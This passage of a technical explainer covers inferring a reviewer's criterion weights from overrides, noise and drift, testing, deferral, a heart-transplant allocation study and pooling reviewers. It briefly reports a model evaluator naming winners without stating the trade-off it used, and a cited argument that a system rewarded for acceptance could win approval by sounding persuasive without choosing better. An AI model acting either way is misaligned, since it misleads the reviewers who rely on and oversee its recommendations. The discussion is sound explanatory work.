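The square root of D comes from balancing two terms in the regret bound. Sakaue runs several copies of the learner, each with a setting e between 0 and 1. A copy with a small e learns slowly, but errors harm it less. Its regret is at most √d/e + eD, up to constants. If D is larger than √d, the best setting makes the two terms equal, at d^(1/4)√D each. Since D is unknown, the system averages the copies' weights, giving more influence to copies that have done well. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, as in the purchasing example, and the score differences within each menu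 are bounded, the bound improves to order log(d + 1) + √(D log(d + 1)).

Errors do less damage here than in exact cutting because the learner moves its estimate and never excludes any weights. A choice misleads it only if (w* − ŵ)·δ is negative, meaning that δ points away from the true weights. For the mistaken override that empties the version space, the product is 0.032, so it would have done this learner no harm. The centroid gives quality a weight of 0.096 and the true weight is 0.2, so a push towards quality is partly a push in the right direction.

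The guarantee is weaker if errors never stop. A reviewer who errs in 10% of cases and loses 0.05 each time adds 50 to D over 10,000 cases. D keeps growing in proportion to T, so the bound grows like √T. The average regret per case still falls to zero, but the total is no longer finite. Regret measured against the best options on the menus also includes D itself.

Random errors allow a finite total in a related problem, contextual search. In each round, the system sees one criteria vector, guesses its value under w*, and learns only whether the guess was too high or too low. Each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Sakaue shows that the expected sum of the guessing errors is at most of order

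√d / (1 − 2p)²,

however many rounds there are, and that no method can achieve a better rate. The system doesn't need to know p. With p = 0.2, the denominator is 0.36, so the bound is about 2.8 times as large as with perfect answers. With p = 0.4 it is 25 times as large.

The factor 1 − 2p appears because wrong answers cancel right ones. If a guess is off by r, a right answer contributes r to the learner's measured progress and a wrong one −r, for an average of (1 − 2p)r. Let E be the expected total error. Sakaue's general bound then gives, up to constants,

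(1 − 2p)E ≤ √d + √(√d × E),

and solving for E produces the square in the denominator. The result requires the error rate to stay below some fixed level under one half even when the guess is almost exact. As with binary search, human errors near a tie probably violate this condition.

### How often people reverse themselves

Studies that ask the same person the same question more than once give some idea of realistic error rates. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six questions, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

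Participants departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time on controversial questions, and about 1% of the time or less on questions where nearly everyone agreed. Two answers from the same person to the same question differ more often than these rates. If someone gives their less common answer 14% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers chosen at random will differ 24% of the time.

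Participants reversed their choices most often when a weighted sum gave the patients similar values. In the larger of the two studies, with 52 participants in the analysis, the correlation between stability on the controversial questions and the gap in the patients' estimated values was 0.43. This supports the logistic model's assumption that errors become rarer as the gap grows. Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause, since answers that departed from a participant's usual choice took longer on average. The larger study also showed a confirmation window after every choice, but participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials. A department that wants to detect slips should therefore repeat the question later instead of adding an "are you sure?" button.

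*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. Average reversal rates ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the question, and were lowest where nearly all the features favoured the same patient. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study with similar rates, in which 8% to 20% of participants switched sides on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

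These were laypeople making hypothetical choices, and a purchasing reviewer with years of experience may be more consistent. The averages also hide large differences between people. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable in both their repeated answers and their fitted weights than for those who were stable in both. A department should measure how often its own reviewer is inconsistent before choosing β or a tolerance.

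### Changing the questions to fit the model

An analyst can also try to change how people answer so that their answers better fit the assumed model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in experiments reported in 2026 in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour.) Participants learned a delivery game with fixed points for moves, coins and reaching the goal, then compared pairs of short routes.

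There are at least two sensible ways to compare unfinished routes. Partial return adds up the points earned so far, while regret measures how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones. A route that collects a coin but leads away from the goal can do better on partial return and worse on regret. A learner that assumes the wrong measure will misinterpret the answers.

The researchers tried to steer people towards each measure in three ways.

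| Change | Participants per group | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Display the measure beside each route | 39 to 43 | Clear shift towards either measure |
| Teach people to calculate the measure | 10 | Clear shift towards either; in a new game, only partial return carried over |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift; significant only for partial return |

The first change is a proof of concept, because calculating the measure requires the values that the learner is trying to find. Rewording the question is easy, but its effects are unpredictable. In a version of the game with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to use a third measure, based on expected outcomes, but it significantly shifted answers towards regret. Better-fitting answers usually helped the learner recover the game's scoring, but after people learned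 to compare routes by partial return, a learner using that measure did comparatively poorly.

One objection is that such changes shape the preferences they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the changes alter only how people express their values. This claim is reasonable in the game, because the researchers supplied the scoring and could check the results against it. A purchasing department has no such check. If it displays each supplier's weighted total and the reviewer begins to follow the totals, the answers will fit a weighted sum very well, but the inferred weights will be the system's rather than the reviewer's. The paper also cites evidence that people change their answers when they believe the answers will train a system, and it concludes that such judgements resemble survey responses more than observations of stable preferences.

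The objection is weaker when the change only clarifies the question. Asking which supplier is better on the listed criteria, leaving aside company rules, specifies what to judge without suggesting an answer. To check for unwanted influence, the department can assign wordings at random and compare the resulting weights. A difference shows that the wording affects the weights, but not which version is closer to the reviewer's considered view.

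### Telling error, bias, context and drift apart

We know that choosing K over J was a slip only because the example specifies the true weights. Judging from the record alone, it could equally be a sensible choice. A reviewer who refuses any supplier with quality below 0.4 would reject J, whose quality is 0.3, and could still have made both earlier overrides. A reviewer whose priorities have since changed could also have made those overrides and now prefer K. For example, new weights of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) would make K worth 0.52 and J 0.48.

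| Source | How it appears in the record | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Contradictions, mostly near ties | Repeat the question after a short delay; the answers vary |
| Stable bias | Often no contradictions at all | Change something irrelevant, such as the order of the criteria; the weights shift |
| Context dependence | Contradictions between different kinds of menu | Ask about the same trade-off at other score levels; the answer changes, and does so reliably |
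| Drift | Later choices contradict earlier ones | Repeat old questions after different delays; longer delays bring more reversals |

Suppose the department asks about J and K again a few days later. If the reviewer picks J this time, the first answer was probably a slip. If the reviewer picks K again, the department can raise both quality scores by 0.2 and ask once more. A reviewer with a minimum standard for quality will then choose the supplier that saves more. A reviewer whose priorities have changed will still choose the higher-quality supplier, and will also prefer A to B if asked the first comparison again.

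A stable bias is the hardest kind of mistake to detect because the reviewer gives the same answer each time the question is repeated, and choices alone may not be enough to distinguish the bias from a preference.

Context dependence is common enough to expect. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) lists shortcuts that people describe when allocating kidneys. Some people treat the number of dependents as "none" or "any". Others count how many features favour each patient and ignore the size of the differences. The purchasing reviewer is evidently not just counting features, since A beat B and C beat D on two of the three criteria, yet the reviewer chose B and D.

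Cousins and colleagues propose a two-stage model to represent such shortcuts. The first stage transforms each score, for example by applying a threshold, and the transformation may depend on the other scores. The second stage combines the results into a choice. Logistic choice with a weighted sum is the special case in which the first stage only multiplies each score by a constant. In their kidney-allocation tests, the two-stage models predicted choices at least as well as earlier models. If a reviewer's errors cluster in one region of the scores, an analyst should try a threshold or an interaction before increasing the assumed noise.

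Detecting drift takes more data. Suppose a reviewer reverses 24% of their answers when asked the same questions a day later. With 50 repeated questions at each delay, the difference between the reversal rates at two delays has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so only a rise of about 17 points would be clear. The analyst can also use ordinary overrides by fitting separate weights to early and late cases, but estimation error alone will make the two sets of weights differ.

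A reviewer may look inconsistent partly because each model is fitted to only a few answers. To estimate this effect in their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 77.7%. Models of a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule without error agreed on only 89.3%, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency within a person may come from having just 60 answers per session.

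Over two weeks, drift seems modest for most people. Keswani and colleagues found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a rank correlation of −0.12 between time apart and agreement. For the least stable participants, however, three of four tests showed a model's errors increasing with the number of questions answered since it was trained.

If the reviewer's priorities have changed, the usual remedy is to give old overrides less influence. Multiplying each override's weight by 0.98 whenever a new one arrives leaves the equivalent of about 50 recent overrides. This makes the estimate noisier, so it handles random error poorly. To reduce random error, the analyst should pool as many choices as possible. Half-space constraints need an explicit expiry date, because an old constraint otherwise permanently excludes the reviewer's new preference weights.

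A change in a reviewer's choices is not always a good reason to update the weights. Many participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. The choices alone are not enough to tell which. A department could check whether the pattern disappears after a break, which would suggest fatigue, and then show the reviewer the early and late weights and ask which set to use for future recommendations.

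## Testing the learned weights and putting them to use

Weights that reproduce every recorded override can still predict the reviewer's next choice badly, because many other weight vectors reproduce the same record. Before relying on an estimate, a department should set aside some of the reviewer's choices, fit the weights to the rest, and count how many of the held-out choices the weights predict correctly.

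### Predicting held-out choices

Testing only on overrides is misleading because, ties aside, the weights that produced the recommendations mispredict every override and correctly predict every acceptance. New weights will therefore tend to look better than the old ones on overrides and worse on acceptances, whatever their quality. Testing on choices the reviewer made without seeing a recommendation avoids this problem, as does testing on comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Holding out the most recent cases is also better than holding out a random sample, because a random split can put near-identical purchases in both the training and test sets.

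The learned weights should predict the reviewer's answers more accurately than equal weights do, but the reviewer's own consistency limits how accurate they can be. If the reviewer departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, even perfect weights will predict only about 86% of answers. To compare two sets of weights, the analyst should use the cases where their predictions differ. If they differ on 20 cases and one set is right on 13 of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

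An overall agreement rate mixes close calls with easy ones, so the analyst should sort the test cases by the predicted difference in value between the options. Under the logistic model with β = 10, a reviewer who really has these weights agrees with the prediction 62% of the time when the difference is 0.05, 82% when it is 0.15 and 95% when it is 0.3. Misses on near-ties are therefore normal, but frequent misses at large differences suggest a veto, an omitted criterion or a badly wrong weight.

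The held-out cases can also show whether a weighted sum is adequate. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) used 332,349 hotel reviews with six criteria to compare it with a more flexible model, which assumes only that a higher score never lowers the overall rating. The mean squared error on held-out reviews was 0.245 for the weighted sum and 0.217 for the flexible model. They estimate that about 0.204 of each figure was noise that no such model could remove. The flexible model improved predictions by only 12%, but it removed 69% of the avoidable error. It also showed that an extra star matters more at the bottom of the scale than at the top, which a weighted sum cannot represent. A department that only wants predictions might reasonably keep the weighted sum, but one that wants to publish what its reviewers value has more reason to try the flexible model.

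### Deferring when the remaining weights disagree

The analyst next checks whether the recommendation depends on which weights in the version space are right. For two options, the analyst solves two linear programs to find the minimum and maximum of w·δ over the version space. If both have the same sign, all weights in the version space favour the same option.

After the two overrides in the running example, the supplier at (0.3, 0.7, 0.5) beats the one at (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) by between 0.07 and 0.29, so the system can recommend it. But the difference between (0.25, 0.75, 0.25) and (0.73, 0.23, 0.73) could be anything from −0.23 to 0.23. Here the system can defer by showing the menu with no recommendation and letting the reviewer choose. This also produces useful evidence, because the reviewer makes a blind choice about a trade-off that the record has not settled.

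Sampling is a rougher check, but it also estimates how much of the version space favours each option. *PREF-XAI* (2026) describes a random walk that draws 10,000 weight vectors from the compatible region. If 10,000 independent draws all favour the same option, the share of the region that favours a different option is probably below 0.03%. Draws from a random walk are not fully independent, so the assurance is somewhat weaker.

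A system that defers has a coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and an error rate on those cases. If the reviewer's preferences follow a weighted sum and every recorded choice is correct, the system makes no errors when it decides only the cases on which the whole version space agrees. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed in 2010 that no other error-free rule has higher coverage, as *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) explains.

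Real evaluators do not meet those conditions. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied the evaluation of language-model answers against lists of criteria, which often leave out how to trade one criterion against another. Given no trade-off, the model GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 176 of 400 trials where the criteria conflicted, and in 119 of those 176 it did not state the trade-off it had relied on.

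Their alternative is to keep a set of admissible weights and decide only when all of them agree. They tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which people compare two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and pick the better one overall. The baseline rule decides only if one answer is at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one. For each of 80 evaluators, the researchers took up to four early comparisons in which the criteria conflicted and turned the evaluator's overall preferences into half-space constraints on the weights. They applied the resulting weight sets to 4,847 later comparisons.

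| Decisions | Number where the evaluator had a preference | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rule | 3,269 | 23 | 0.7% |
| Added by the evaluator's own weight set | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |

The weight sets added 110 decisions, including four where the evaluator saw a tie, and raised coverage by 2.3 percentage points. The 15% error rate is much better than guessing, but about 20 times the baseline rate. Asking more questions did not help. With up to eight questions per evaluator, 16 of 95 added decisions were wrong, and the number of evaluators whose answers no weights could satisfy rose from two to four. Careless answers or preferences that do not follow a weighted sum could explain these failures, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

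Disagreement among admissible weights is still a good guide to which decisions a person should review. In a second dataset, HUMAINE, people scored answers on four criteria. Pan and colleagues allowed each criterion any weight from 0.2 to 0.4 and compared the result with a rule that weighted all four equally. The admissible weights disagreed on only 8.3% of the equal-weight rule's 26,710 decisions, but those decisions included 263 of its 487 errors. A statistical model trained to predict errors caught about as many when allowed to flag the same number of decisions.

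### The heart-transplant study

Zilberstein and colleagues tested learned weights with people and then used the weights to design a policy. Their participants compared outcomes for the whole US heart-transplant system, such as 9.7 against 10.4 years of life gained per donor heart, instead of choosing between individual patients. The researchers argue that people should say what the system ought to achieve, and that optimization should then determine which patients to prioritise.

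Twenty-six people completed the hybrid algorithm's questions about six objectives. They answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Each person then answered ten random validation questions, and the researchers compared those answers with the ones predicted from that person's weights.

| Tolerance | Agreement, all answers | Agreement without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
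| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

With a tolerance of 0.1, an answer counts as agreement unless the weights favour the other option by more than 0.1. The 93.6% agreement rate is therefore less impressive than it looks. If the random questions covered the possible profiles evenly, coin flips would produce roughly 75% agreement at that tolerance and 50% at zero tolerance.

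The remaining 6.4% of answers are informative. The algorithm aimed for a weight error of at most 0.05. If participants had made no mistakes and their preferences had followed a weighted sum, no prediction could have favoured the wrong option by more than about 0.07. Contradictions larger than 0.1 must therefore come from mistakes or from preferences that a weighted sum does not capture.

Ten questions are too few to judge how well the weights fit any one person. Accuracy varied between participants with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, but chance alone would produce about 13.5.

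Thirteen participants had explained at least one answer in writing. The researchers also asked three language models to predict these participants' validation answers from their earlier answers and explanations. In one variant, the researchers also gave the language model the prediction from the learned weights. In another, they used the weights' prediction for every question with a predicted difference above 0.1 and the language model's prediction for the rest.

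| Language model | Answers and explanations only | With the weights' prediction | Weights decide clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

The learned weights alone reached 82.3%, only four questions out of 130 ahead of the best language-model result. That lead is too small to prove that the weighted sum is better, but the comparison does show that the explanations contained no easily extracted information that the weights had missed. At least two of the language models are small, and a stronger model might do better.

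### From weights to a policy

The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy on data from January to March 2019 to maximise the resulting weighted sum. They then simulated the policy on the patients and donor hearts of the following nine months. The table compares it with the current US policy, with a greedy rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years, and with the best allocation possible with perfect foresight.

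| Objective | Average weight (standard deviation) | Current | Greedy | Optimized | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplants within one year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
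| Transplants for patients who are hard to match | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per donor heart | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Weighted value | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Ratio to perfect foresight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The greedy rule ignores the elicited weights, yet it achieves 0.122 of the optimized policy's 0.133 improvement over the current policy, or about 92%. Training on the weights added the last 0.011, nearly all of it from more transplants for the two disadvantaged groups. That may matter a great deal to those patients, but the rise from 0.66 to 0.95 comes mostly from pursuing life years. The weights were also needed to find that the greedy rule's ratio was 0.92 and that participants cared enough about life years for the rule to be a good policy.

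The ratios depend on where the value scale starts. Adding 0.04 to every policy's value raises the current policy's ratio from 0.66 to 0.69 without changing any preference. A more stable measure is how much of the gap between the current policy and perfect foresight each alternative closes. The greedy rule closes 77% of the gap, and the optimized policy closes 84%.

The ranking of these policies barely depends on the exact weights. The optimized policy does better than the current one on every objective except distance. It also beats the greedy rule for anyone who gives the two disadvantaged groups a combined weight above about 11%, whatever their other weights. The average combined weight here is 19%. Precise weights are more useful for training a policy than for choosing among these three.

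The simulation also relies on predicted life years, both to choose patients and to score the results. The prediction model used data up to 2022, which includes the test period, so its forecasts may be more accurate than those a real policy could have used at the time.

The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. The researchers excluded another 22 people who started but did not finish. If they left because the trade-offs were hard or the questions didn't fit how they think, the accuracy figures are too favourable. The study also used designed questions about hypothetical outcomes, so its average of 40 questions doesn't indicate how many ordinary overrides a department would need.

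### Combining several reviewers

One reason to average people's weights is that the option that scores highest under the average weights also has the highest total value across the group. This is because an option's value under the average weights equals the average of its values under each person's weights. If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option also scores higher under the average weights.

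The average depends on how the analyst scales each reviewer's weights beforehand. If the weights sum to 1, every reviewer contributes the same total. If each weight vector has length 1, a reviewer who weighs three criteria equally contributes 1.73 times as much in total as one who cares about a single criterion.

Averages also hide disagreement among participants. In the transplant study, the weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few participants must have cared about these patients far more than the rest did. With 26 participants, even the order of the top two objectives is uncertain.

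Suppose one purchasing reviewer has weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on quality, saving and speed, and another has (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Their average is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45).

| Supplier's scores | Value to the first reviewer | Value to the second reviewer | Value under average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.9) | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| (0.62, 0.5, 0.62) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

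The average weights select the third supplier, which is neither reviewer's first choice. This is a sensible compromise for a purchase both reviewers have to accept. If they handle separate purchases, both will keep overriding the automated choice, so the department should keep separate weights for each reviewer.

Fitting one set of weights to everyone's pooled choices differs from averaging and gives less predictable results. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the standard logistic fit ranks options by their Borda scores when data is unlimited and the model is fully flexible. An option's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative, so the ranking can depend on which alternatives people saw.

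A pooled fit can even rank an option above one that every reviewer prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Disputed comparisons pull the fitted weights in opposite directions, which keeps them small. The fit then prioritizes comparisons that are frequent or involve large score differences, and it may get a comparison with a small difference wrong even when everyone agrees on it. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can persist in more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree. For weighted sums, they show that it disappears under suitable assumptions when the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal score differences. Ordinary overrides will rarely meet these conditions, so fitting each reviewer separately and averaging afterwards is safer.

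Fitting separate weights for each reviewer requires enough data from each one. If shared weights predict a reviewer's held-out choices as well as the reviewer's own weights do, there is little reason to keep both. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system learns a few common patterns of preference from all reviewers and represents each reviewer as a mixture of them. With 20 criteria and three patterns, the system has to estimate only three numbers for a new reviewer, which it can do from a few comparisons.

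Reviewers may also disagree about the scores, and combining their weights does not solve that problem. Pan and colleagues predicted evaluators' overall choices with the baseline rule, first from each evaluator's own scores and then from the average scores of three other people. On the same 2,707 comparisons, the error rate rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. It was about as high with one other person's scores. A department should therefore check that its reviewers accept the recorded scores before it attributes their disagreements to different weights.

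Differences between reviewers can affect many decisions. Kitch and Shah analysed reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, in which reviewers scored each paper on contribution, soundness and presentation and also gave an overall rating. They estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three scores into a rating. Under a simplified model of the decision process, replacing each reviewer's rating with the one the group would give for the same scores would change nearly 16% of decisions. Some reviewers who departed from the group may have had good reasons that the three scores did not capture, so a large departure justifies a second look at the case but does not prove an error.

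### Interpreting a falling override rate

A falling override rate may mean that the weights have improved, that the menus have become easier, or that the reviewer is checking less carefully. Suppose a reviewer would disagree with 20% of recommendations after careful thought and notices 80% of those cases. The override rate is then 16%. It falls to 8% if better weights halve the bad recommendations, but also if the recommendations stay the same and the reviewer notices only 40% of the bad ones.

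A change in the review form can have a similar effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Requiring a reviewer to name a replacement may likewise reduce overrides.

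Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required applying the reporting rules. Those with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong figures, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. A purchasing reviewer might similarly catch an absurd recommendation but miss one that gets a subtle trade-off wrong, and errors in the weights are most likely to appear in those subtle trade-offs.

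A department should not make a low override rate the system's objective. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people prefer fluent, agreeable and confident output even when it makes them less sceptical. A system rewarded for acceptance could therefore improve its score by presenting its choices more persuasively, without improving the choices themselves.

Fewer overrides also slow further learning. Under the centroid rule, eleven overrides are sure to remove 99% of the version space. Collecting them takes about 69 cases at an override rate of 16%, but 550 at 2%. Later overrides tend to involve closer calls, on which reviewers make more mistakes. The system can keep gathering evidence by deferring to the reviewer on unsettled cases and occasionally adding comparison queries.

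To find out whether the recommendations have improved, the department can track how often blind choices differ from them. It should also apply the old and new weights to the same set of past menus, so that a change in the menus is not mistaken for a change in the weights. The blind sample has to be fairly large. With 50 blind cases in each period, a fall in disagreement from 20% to 10% is only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 200 in each period, the same fall is 2.8 standard errors.
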